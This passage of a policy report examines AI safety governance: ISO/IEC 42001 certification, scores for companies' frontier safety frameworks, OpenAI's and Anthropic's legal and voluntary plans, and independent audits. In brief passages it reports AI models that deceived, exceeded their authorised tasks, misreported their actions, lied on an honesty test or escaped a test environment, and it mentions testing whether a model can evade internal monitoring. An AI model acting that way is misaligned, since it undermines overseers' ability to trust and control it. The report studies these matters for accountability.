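Boiral and colleagues, who compiled these figures, warn that the literature is too optimistic. In 81 per cent of the studies, researchers measured environmental effects by asking for people's impressions, and only 14 per cent used databases such as the Toxics Release Inventory. The respondents were usually environmental managers, who often ran the certified system and had reason to call it a success. The compiled figures also count studies, so they don't show how large the benefits were.

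Eleven of the studies in the review found that some firms adopted the standard superficially, mostly for their image. Aravind and Christmann's 2011 study, also in the review, found no significant difference in environmental performance between certified and uncertified plants overall. Certified plants that applied the standard thoroughly did better than uncertified ones, but those that applied it poorly did not. A customer who sees only the certificate cannot tell how thoroughly a plant applies the standard. This pattern fits the RAND findings on California's workplace safety programmes.

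### Fewer injuries, but no clear fall in chemical accidents

Research on safety certificates separates the two explanations more clearly. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certifiers' records with government injury data for American workplaces from 1995 to 2016. Ten certifiers supplied just over 1,300 certification records, according to the podcast *Organisational benefits of having a certified occupational health safety management system*. The analysis focused on roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*.

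Workplaces that sought an OHSAS 18001 certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. To estimate what certification added, researchers matched each certified workplace with a similar uncertified one and compared how their injuries changed over several years. They estimated that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20 per cent, and cases in which a worker had to change jobs or limit their duties by 24 per cent.

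To see why the distinction matters, suppose that an ordinary warehouse has 10 injuries a year and a warehouse that is about to seek a certificate has 8. If certification cuts its injuries by 20 per cent, it will have

8 × 0.8 = 6.4

injuries a year, or 36 per cent fewer than the ordinary warehouse. A customer choosing a supplier can rely on the whole 36 per cent. A government thinking of making certificates compulsory should count on at most the 20 per cent, because forcing every warehouse to get one would not turn the careless ones into the kind that volunteer. The benefit might well be smaller for firms that never wanted a certificate.

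Nobody assigned the certificates at random and employers reported their own injuries, so BSI, which sells these certificates, went too far when it wrote that the research "conclusively" proved the benefits of such a standard. The newer standard, ISO 45001, also differs from the one in the study. It covers stress, harassment and burnout as well as physical safety, according to Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace*.

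Injuries are also a poor guide to disasters, as the Texas City explosion showed. A study led by the economist Huan Li looked directly at accidents in the American chemical industry from 1995 to 2010. During that period, the industry's trade association added certification by outside auditors to its safety programme, Responsible Care. The researchers compared accidents at members' plants with accidents at similar plants outside the programme, before and after the change, and found that certification had no statistically significant effect.

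This finding does not support the idea that certificates prevent catastrophes, and it is closer than the injury study to the question that AI raises. The audits may still have helped, because accidents are rare enough that a study can miss a moderate improvement.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The AI standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, whatever its size. A hospital that buys software to read X-rays can seek the same certificate as a company that trains frontier models. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which have the same numbers and titles as in ISO's other management standards. The company whose model writes attack code might apply them like this:

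| Clause | What the firm must do | What the company might do |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Decide what the system covers and whose expectations matter | Include its public chat assistant |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | Name an executive who can delay a release |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks and effects on people, and choose controls | Rate help for amateur hackers as a serious risk and choose a filter |
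| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and documents | Train the staff who review suspicious accounts |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and the assessments | Test the filter before each release |
| 9. Evaluation | Measure results, audit itself and report to management | Find that two releases have no test record |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and their causes | Block any release that lacks a test record |

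Under clause 6, the firm must identify what could go wrong, assess how serious and likely each risk is, and decide which risks need action. It then chooses controls and checks them against a list in Annex A. Mohandas's guide to the annex counts 38 controls under nine objectives, covering topics such as policies, data, the life cycle of an AI system, information for users, and suppliers. A firm does not have to adopt all of them, but it must write a "statement of applicability" that justifies each one it includes or leaves out.

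The same clause requires an impact assessment, which makes the firm look beyond its own interests. Advisera's *ISO 42001 Requirements* explains that the firm must document how its system could affect people and society, including through misuse, and use the results to improve how it handles risks. A successful attack on a hospital might cost the firm little, but the assessment should still record the harm to patients. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on when to carry out such an assessment and how to document it.

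ISO and IEC deliberately left detailed guidance on management processes out of ISO/IEC 42001 so that firms could combine it with other frameworks and their own experience. As a result, the standard doesn't list dangerous capabilities to test for or require developers to run any specific test. The EU's Code of Practice is much more specific about what developers of the largest models have to examine.

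### What an auditor examines

Certification begins with a two-stage audit. Auditors first read the firm's documents to see whether it is ready, then check whether staff follow them. At the hacking-model company, they might ask for the risk assessment, interview the executive who can delay a release, and check a sample of past releases for test records. A certificate generally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

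Auditors who check a sample can easily miss a failure. Suppose a company made 400 changes to its models in a year and skipped a required test on 10 of them. An auditor who picks 20 changes at random has about a 60 per cent chance of picking none of those 10. She may still find other evidence, such as an internal audit that mentions the problem, and a company that expects her visit has a reason to keep its records complete.

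ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets extra rules for certifiers of AI management systems (ISO/IEC, 2025). Accreditation bodies can use it to judge whether a certifier's staff are competent. The final draft required certifiers to define what their auditors must know about AI techniques, relevant laws and the client's business (ISO/IEC, 2025). One person rarely has all these skills, so a certifier may assemble a team that covers them. The length of an audit depends partly on how many people work on the client's AI systems.

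To limit conflicts of interest, the draft also bars a certifier from advising a client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, because it would then be auditing its own advice. Nor may it carry out the client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". During an audit it may point out a weakness but not recommend a particular solution. These rules prevent a certifier from earning consulting fees from its clients, but the clients still choose the certifier and pay for the audit.

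### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies only to the activities in its scope, which the firm proposes. When Amazon's cloud business announced its first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024, it listed four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers; the office assistant Q Business; and two tools that extract text from documents and speech. The certificate did not cover Amazon's other AI products, such as the voice assistant Alexa. Amazon's management system also does not control how other companies trained the models they offer through Bedrock.

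A narrow scope could leave out a frontier developer's most dangerous work. If the company with the hacking model certified only "the provision of its chat assistant", auditors would have no reason to examine an unreleased model in a test environment like the one OpenAI's models escaped. A customer should therefore check whether the scope includes research, training and internal use, and which offices it covers.

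Even a certificate with a broad scope covers the management system, not the models. ISO/IEC treats certifying an AI product as a separate task that requires a different kind of scheme. Such a scheme can reuse the management system certificate to avoid repeating checks.

### No level of acceptable risk

A firm that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 decides for itself how much risk to accept. Suppose two developers test their models on the same simulated network attacks. One requires extra safeguards before it releases a model that completes more than 10 per cent of the attacks, and the other requires them only above 90 per cent. If both document their reasons, run the tests and keep to their limits, both can earn the certificate. An auditor can object if a developer sets no limit or ignores the one it set, but the standard contains no figure she could use to show that 90 per cent is too high.

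A certified AI developer sets its own safety targets, like a food factory that chooses its own cooking temperature, so its certificate shouldn't be treated as a safety rating. The certificate still has some value, because a developer with a good internal audit is more likely to notice when staff skip tests.

### What a certificate is worth in law

CEN, one of the EU's standards bodies, approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in March 2026. National bodies had until September to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. But CEN's approval does not mean that following the standard is enough to satisfy the AI Act. The Act's presumption of compliance covers only "harmonised" standards, which European bodies write at the Commission's request and the Commission then lists in the EU's Official Journal.

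The content of ISO/IEC 42001 does not match the Act either. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system that ensures compliance with the Act, but the standard lets a firm set its own objectives and leave out controls if it justifies the choice. CEN approved the international text without adding anything to link its clauses to the Act's articles.

CEN and its sister body CENELEC therefore started work on a separate standard for the Act's quality management duty. They released a draft, prEN 18286, for public comment in October 2025. If the Commission lists the finished standard, providers of high-risk systems who follow it will be presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Developers of the largest general-purpose models would gain much less, because the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks are in a different part of the Act.

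In the United States, a certificate does not replace anything that the frontier AI laws require. A large developer could mention ISO/IEC 42001 in the part of its framework that must describe how it draws on international standards. But a certification audit would not by itself meet Illinois's audit requirement, because auditors there will have to check whether the developer complies with its framework.

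Some state laws on other uses of AI give more credit to recognised standards. As passed in 2024, Colorado's AI Act covered systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job or a loan. It gave companies a defence if they had found and fixed a violation and otherwise complied with ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework from NIST, the federal standards agency. A 2025 Texas law gives a similar defence to companies that discover a violation through an internal review while following NIST's framework or another recognised one.

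Both defences depend on what the company does, not on whether it holds a certificate. A certificate would help a company show that it followed the standard, but the state's lawyers could reply that the system in dispute was outside the certificate's scope, or that staff had stopped following the procedures after the auditors left.

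## How demanding are the plans that AI firms have written?

Most of the plans contain few commitments that an outsider could check. In the most detailed scoring so far, the best of twelve companies' plans scored 34 per cent and the median 18 per cent. When California's law made such plans enforceable, OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a separate plan for legal purposes and kept its existing policy as a voluntary document. The fine for breaking a legal plan is too small to make a company keep an expensive commitment. Even so, both companies have recently held themselves to internal standards when they had commercial reasons not to.

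### Scores for twelve plans

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the plans that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept.

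A plan gets between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion. A bare mention earns 10 per cent, and a structured approach with important gaps earns 50. "We will" scores higher than "we may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, so Anthropic's overall score is

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 ≈ 34 per cent.

| Company | Finding risks | Analysing risks | Safeguards | Governance | Overall |
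|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
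| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Most companies could improve a lot by copying their competitors. They could gain the most in governance, where the best practices together would earn 75 per cent but the median is 20. The best practices in risk analysis would together earn only 39 per cent, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well.

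### The commonest gaps

Almost no company described a way to discover kinds of risk it had not already listed. None scored above 10 per cent on this, though the EU's code requires developers to look for such risks.

Every company also scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. A company could commit, for instance, to keeping the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people below one in 100,000. Most companies instead used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. For loss of control, they mostly described research they hoped to do and included few safeguards.

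Few plans gave anyone inside the company the independence to challenge a release. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Braithwaite's scheme relied on both a compliance director and internal inspectors.

Vague wording also leaves the company to decide when a promise applies. Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities" or a material increase in performance. In February 2026 it updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Google at first relied on its evaluations of the older model. Google later added that it had done further safety evaluations before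 the launch. Without a definition of "meaningful", an outsider would struggle to show that Google had broken its promise.

xAI's plan is unusual in having numerical limits. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that also grades AI companies, notes two of them. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must lie less than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week after publishing the plan, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time, according to Gallagher. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model made for coding. A later model scored 49 per cent, just within the limit. The number let outsiders see a possible breach at once, but a company that allows its model to lie in 49 per cent of tests has not promised much.

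### What the scores leave out

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' published documents, so a careful company that publishes little can do worse than a careless one that publishes a lot. They gave a company credit for having a threshold even if it was too high to catch a dangerous model. A plan can satisfy many criteria and still be weak, so a low score is better evidence of a weak plan than a high score is of a strong one.

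The choice of criteria affects the ranking too. Meta came slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, a rating project that also considers what companies do outside their plans, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company, write the plan that came third. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether they favoured G42.

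The scores also apply to earlier documents. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers loss of control as well as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The researchers scored Anthropic's voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive than the company's plan for California, so the legally binding plan would probably have scored lower than the 34 per cent Anthropic received.

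### OpenAI's two plans

California's law makes a large developer follow its framework but lets the developer choose which document that is. OpenAI chose a new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which is also the public summary of its plan under the EU's code. OpenAI (2026) said at the same time that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The table compares the new document with the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework.

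| Subject | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| Main risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; manipulation; loss of control | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical threats; AI that improves itself |
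| Models | Those the two laws cover, partly according to computing power | No computing threshold |
| Levels | Three tiers for most risks | "High" and "Critical" |
| Safeguards | "Appropriate" ones, with none assigned to a particular tier | Set standards before a "High" model's release; a halt to development at "Critical" until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards |
| If the risk is too high | No release until further safeguards reduce it enough | No release until safeguards are sufficient |
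| If a rival is less careful | No exception | OpenAI may relax its requirements, under conditions |
| Changes | Published with reasons within 30 days if material | No legal deadline |

The legal plan is stricter in some respects. It has no exception for competition and covers much smaller disasters. It also covers more kinds of risk, although OpenAI calls its approach to one of them, manipulation, "exploratory" and has set no tiers for it.

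But the legal plan contains fewer definite promises. Its second and third tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons closely follow the wording of "High" and "Critical" in the voluntary plan, but omit the safeguards attached to those levels. Suppose OpenAI trains a model that can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended network. The model would be in the second tier, and the voluntary plan would require safeguards of a set standard before release. Under the legal plan, California's attorney general would have to show that the remaining risk was above "acceptable levels". OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier by a "holistic judgment", and it does not define acceptable risk numerically.

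The attorney general might argue that an appendix of OpenAI's voluntary plan, the Preparedness Framework, is part of its legal plan. OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices, and it refers readers to that appendix for details of who approves a release. OpenAI could reply that it named only one document as its framework under the law.

### Anthropic's two plans

When Anthropic endorsed California's bill, it gave its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices the law would formalise. But in December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Anthropic said the older policy would remain voluntary and reflect what the company thought best practice should be, even where that differed from legal requirements.

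Anthropic's legal plan also covers more risks than its voluntary one. It deals with cyberattacks and with radiological and nuclear weapons, for which the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no thresholds. It also describes how Anthropic sorts models into tiers, protects their weights and responds to incidents. However, Gallagher of the Midas Project, which tracks changes in companies' safety policies, calls the legal plan "significantly thinner" than the voluntary policy and criticises it for attaching no binding safeguards to its tiers.

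In its voluntary policy, Anthropic promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as they are now, report on its models' risks every three to six months, and hire an outsider about once a year to check that it followed the main procedures. It also promises to publish any change to the policy by the day it takes effect, whereas California allows 30 days afterwards. The state cannot fine Anthropic for breaking these promises unless they are also in the company's legal plan, but it could still act if Anthropic made misleading public statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

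One reasonable argument for keeping two documents is that a company that risked a fine for every missed goal would set fewer goals. Anthropic's voluntary policy, for example, includes a public list of ambitious ones. But the arrangement also lets a company advertise stronger promises that it can drop without breaking the law, because only the weaker ones are legally binding.

### How Anthropic's policy changed in 2026

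Anthropic dropped one of its strongest promises on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed it to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new version also removed Anthropic's unilateral promise of security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model. That level of security is now a recommendation for the whole industry.

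Anthropic argued mainly that the world could end up less safe if it stopped while less careful developers carried on. Its remaining promises to delay depend on competitors. For example, it will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

It also argued that the old policy discouraged honesty. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since admitting to them could mean an expensive delay. He didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) decided that its latest model was below the old policy's threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling out this capability was becoming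 harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to see it more favourably. The old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them, so they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They value the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Their main worries are that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own plans, and that Anthropic still mostly judges its own progress.

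Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its directors, the power to request an outside review of a risk report. In May it changed its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In July it narrowed the audience for the fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

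### What it costs to break a promise

Suppose a developer has promised to finish a set of tests before releasing a model. The tests are running late, and waiting for them would cost it $50 million in lost profit. If it releases the model anyway, the state has an even chance of finding out and can fine it $1 million. The expected fine is

0.5 × 1 million = 0.5 million dollars,

so the company gains $49.5 million on average by breaking its promise. The fine would have to exceed $100 million to change that. For comparison, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. At that rate it takes in $1 million in less than eight minutes.

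A developer that never promised the tests can release its model on time and pay nothing. When its lawyers decide whether to include the promise, they should count its cost as the cost of keeping it or the expected penalty for breaking it, whichever is lower. With a $1 million fine, that is $0.5 million. If the legislature raises the fine to $200 million, the expected penalty becomes $100 million, so the company would keep the promise and lose the $50 million, which makes the promise a hundred times as expensive to include. Larger fines will therefore make developers keep their promises but also promise less, unless the law sets a minimum for what a plan must contain.

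A fine is not the only possible consequence. The table adds others to it, using invented figures.

| Consequence besides the fine | Expected cost of the breach | Does breaking the promise pay? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.5 million | Yes |
| If discovered, customers take away $170 million of profit | $85.5 million | No |
| If discovered, a court suspends the model until the tests are done, at a cost of $50 million | $25.5 million | Yes |
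| If discovered, a court has the product withdrawn, at a cost of $150 million | $75.5 million | No |
| Skipping the tests adds a 1 per cent chance of owing victims $10 billion | $100.5 million | No |

Damage to a company's reputation can matter far more than the fine, but only if customers learn of the breach and care about it. An order to stop is a weak deterrent if it only imposes the delay the company was trying to avoid, because the order may never come. It is a stronger deterrent if withdrawing a product would hurt the company more than delaying it would have. California's AI law gives nobody the power to stop a release, so an order would need some other legal basis.

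Unlike the other consequences, liability to victims does not depend on what the developer promised. A developer that left the tests out of its plan could still have to pay if a court found it careless, although a broken promise would make carelessness easier to prove. The EU's duty to reduce systemic risks also applies whatever the plan contains. Both give a developer less reason to leave things out. But courts might not hold a developer responsible for an attack that a criminal carried out with its model, and a developer cannot pay damages beyond what it owns.

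### How banks estimated their own risks

A company can also avoid costly safeguards by underestimating its risk, and there is some evidence from banking that firms do this. Regulators make banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that they can absorb losses. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany adopted in 2007, a bank could calculate how much capital it needed using its own model of how likely borrowers were to default. If the standard rules required 80,000 euros of capital for a loan of 1 million euros, a bank whose model rated the borrower as half as risky might need only 40,000 euros.

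Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German loans in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (*Journal of Finance*, 2022). Banks moved their loans in stages from the standard rules to the banks' own risk models, so the researchers could compare loans under the two systems. Borrowers whose loans were under the models defaulted more often than the banks had predicted. Banks that stood to gain more from low estimates underestimated defaults by a wider margin. The banks also charged higher interest on loans under the models, which suggests that their loan officers knew the risk was greater than the banks had reported.

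The problem arose even though supervisors had to approve the models before banks could use them. The banks' experience should worry anyone who relies on AI developers' own tests, because a low result can likewise spare the company expensive safeguards. Researchers could catch the banks' errors by counting thousands of defaults, but they can't check AI developers' tests by counting catastrophes.

### When OpenAI shelved a model

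Companies sometimes choose the safer option even when it costs more. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond what users had asked. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Astra did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it reported what it had done.

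The decision shows that an internal standard can stop a commercially important release, since OpenAI had meant the model to power ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. It is weaker evidence that the plan required by law stopped the release. OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, so the attorney general would have found it hard to prove a breach if OpenAI had released the model.

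OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Businesses may not want a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. After the Hugging Face break-in and the European Commission's warning about recalls, another incident would have harmed the company more than usual.

### When Anthropic declared its own threshold met

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026, in a filing for its planned public share sale, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its voluntary policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

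The policy sets two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. The second, which Anthropic judged it had met, is that it must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. Anthropic gives an example. If progress normally makes training nine times as effective in a year, doubling the pace means two years' progress in one, or

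9 × 9 = 81 times.

It must also be plausible that automating research caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even faster progress. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Its newest released model had probably not met the threshold.

Five days earlier, the non-profit evaluator METR had published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold with its models of 15 July. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, but Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July.

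Anthropic could have waited for clearer evidence, so the declaration suggests it took its threshold seriously. But declaring the threshold met is much less burdensome under the new policy than it might have been under the old one. Anthropic does not have to pause, though it does have to carry out ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all its important AI development, examine its models for dangerous tendencies, get better at finding ways around its own safeguards, and publish reports on this work for outside review. It had launched the security research by April, and according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached its target for testing safeguards on 6 October.

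The planned share sale gave Anthropic another reason to be candid, because investors can sue over misleading statements in the filing for the sale. That pressure came from securities law and would apply even to a company with no safety plan.

Outsiders cannot check the decision for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much it expects them to speed up its research.

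## How can outsiders check that a firm follows its plan?

Outsiders need to see a firm's internal records to check whether it follows its plan, and AI developers control access to most of theirs. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, but each developer will choose and pay its own auditor. In an experiment in India, auditors reported factories' pollution far more honestly when the factories neither chose nor paid them.

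### How a skipped test could come to light

Suppose the company with the hacking model trains a stronger successor and lets all its engineers use it, but does not sell it. In its plan, the company committed to testing whether such a model can get around internal monitoring, and to doing so before staff use the model widely. Managers are in a hurry and skip the test.

| Channel | What it could reveal | Why it might miss the skipped test |
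|---|---|---|
| Published reports | What the company promised | No model report is due until release |
| Incident reports | Serious harm, or deception that greatly raises the risk | Skipping a test is not an incident |
| Whistleblowers | The skipped test itself | Few people may know about it, and they may fear for their jobs |
| Subpoenas | Emails, test records and testimony | Lawyers must first suspect something |
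| Inspections | How the model and its safeguards work | The American state laws provide for no inspectors |
| Audits | A missing test record | The audit is annual and may cover only a sample |

The confidential summaries that developers send to state officials might not reveal the gap either. California and Illinois require a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that made no assessment has nothing to summarise. An official might ask why no summary had arrived, but only if they knew the model existed.

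Employees remain the likeliest source, but an engineer outside the safety team may not know that the plan required a test.

The European Commission can inspect models directly, but the AI Act's exemption for research makes it uncertain how far this power extends to models that a company has never put on the market.

### The Illinois audit, step by step

A developer must first find an auditor. The act passed by the Illinois General Assembly requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists. The state does not license auditors or approve the developer's choice, and the developer can use the same firm every year.

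The act does not define the "financial interest" that disqualifies an auditor. Owning shares would clearly count, but a business partnership might not. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consultancy Accenture as one of the company's evaluators, and Accenture also helps its clients adopt Anthropic's models. A strict reading of the act could disqualify Accenture from auditing Anthropic.

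The auditor then receives all the materials she reasonably needs. The developer may make her read them on its premises and may restrict her note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets but make skipped tests harder to find, because she may have to compare the date each of hundreds of model versions reached staff with the date it was tested. The act also doesn't expressly entitle her to interview employees or try out a model.

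The auditor can, however, check the records of models that the company uses only internally, because the section of the act that she audits also covers their risks.

Next the auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied". The act does not define this phrase, which in other areas of law usually means meeting the essential requirements despite minor lapses. Suppose a plan promises ten days of outside testing for each new model, and the developer tests eleven models for ten days but the twelfth for only four. It has kept its promise for 92 per cent of the models, but the lapse is not minor if the twelfth is by far the most dangerous. Two competent auditors could therefore disagree about whether the developer substantially complied.

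The details of an audit matter more than its verdict. The auditor must explain any material deviations from the plan and assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the plan. A developer that passes the audit can still be sued, because the penalty for breaking a plan has no exception for developers that have substantially complied.

The developer has 30 days to publish the results after it receives the report, but the act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. State officials receive the same redacted copy as the public. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full text. The attorney general might obtain it with a subpoena, but she may not know she has a reason to seek it if the developer has removed the worst finding as a trade secret.

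### A "superior" peanut plant

An audit can fail badly when the firm arranges it. Peanut Corporation of America made peanut butter and peanut paste for large food manufacturers. In 2008 a private auditor from AIB International rated its plant in Blakely, Georgia, "superior". Within months the company's products caused a nationwide *Salmonella* outbreak that killed nine people and sickened more than 700.

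The company had paid for the audit that its customers relied on, and it knew in advance when the auditor would come. The New York Times reported in March 2009 that he specialised in fresh produce and did not know that peanuts readily carry *Salmonella*. The company's laboratory tests had repeatedly found the bacteria, and it had shipped products anyway. The FDA obtained the test results only after the outbreak, by invoking a law against bioterrorism.

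Nestlé had sent its own inspectors to the company's plants in earlier years and decided not to buy from it. Those inspectors worked for a buyer that would suffer if the food made people ill, whereas AIB's auditor worked for the seller.

Illinois's law addresses two of these weaknesses by requiring AI auditors to have relevant expertise and letting them see internal test results. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The peanut case doesn't show how often this arrangement leads to false reports, because people investigate audits mainly after a disaster.

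### When factories could not choose their auditors

An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, measured the problem directly. The state makes many polluting factories hire a private environmental auditor every year. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system at 473 factories over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

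The researchers picked about half the factories at random to continue choosing and paying their own auditors. They randomly assigned auditors to the other factories and paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers went back to some of these factories to repeat the measurements. In the second year, the assigned auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors made them up so that the factories would pass.

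Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more honest at the factories that had not hired them, so the difference came from incentives and not just character.

Factories under the new system also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about 21 units if factories' emissions typically differ from the average by 100 units. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the regulator could close them.

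This is stronger evidence than most studies of safety plans offer, because the researchers randomly chose which factories got the new system. But they introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so they could not tell how much each contributed.

Central payment would be the easiest of the three to copy for AI. Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of running its law, and it could collect auditors' fees in the same way. Random assignment requires a pool of qualified auditors, and there may be only a handful. A second team could repeat a model's test if the developer had kept that version of the model and the test software, but this would not show whether managers had decided to ignore the original result.

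Gujarat's auditors checked limits the state had set, whereas an AI auditor, even an equally honest one, would check limits the developer had set for itself.

### Government-licensed auditors

Some legislators want the government to decide who may audit AI developers. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan draft federal bill, the "Great American AI Act", under which the government would license and oversee "independent verification organizations". Large developers would have to hire one for their audits. In 2026, Virginia passed a law, SB 384, that requires state officials to study whether such a scheme would be feasible and what effects it would have.

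Licensing gives auditors a reason not to be lenient. In Illinois, an auditor who overlooks a skipped test may please the client and be hired again. An auditor who needed a licence to work would risk losing it, along with every client, if the government discovered the omission. The United States introduced a similar system for company accounts in 2002, after auditors missed large frauds at Enron and elsewhere. A national board now registers and inspects the firms that audit public companies.

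However, the developer would still choose its auditor from the licensed ones, so auditors could compete for business by being as lenient as the government tolerated. The government would also need enough expertise to recognise a bad audit, for instance by repeating some of the auditors' work, as the engineers in Gujarat did. Without such experts, it would license auditors mostly on whether they had filled in the application properly.

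Virginia's officials could compare letting developers choose among licensed bodies with having the state assign the bodies. The evidence from Gujarat favours assignment by the state.

### METR inside Anthropic

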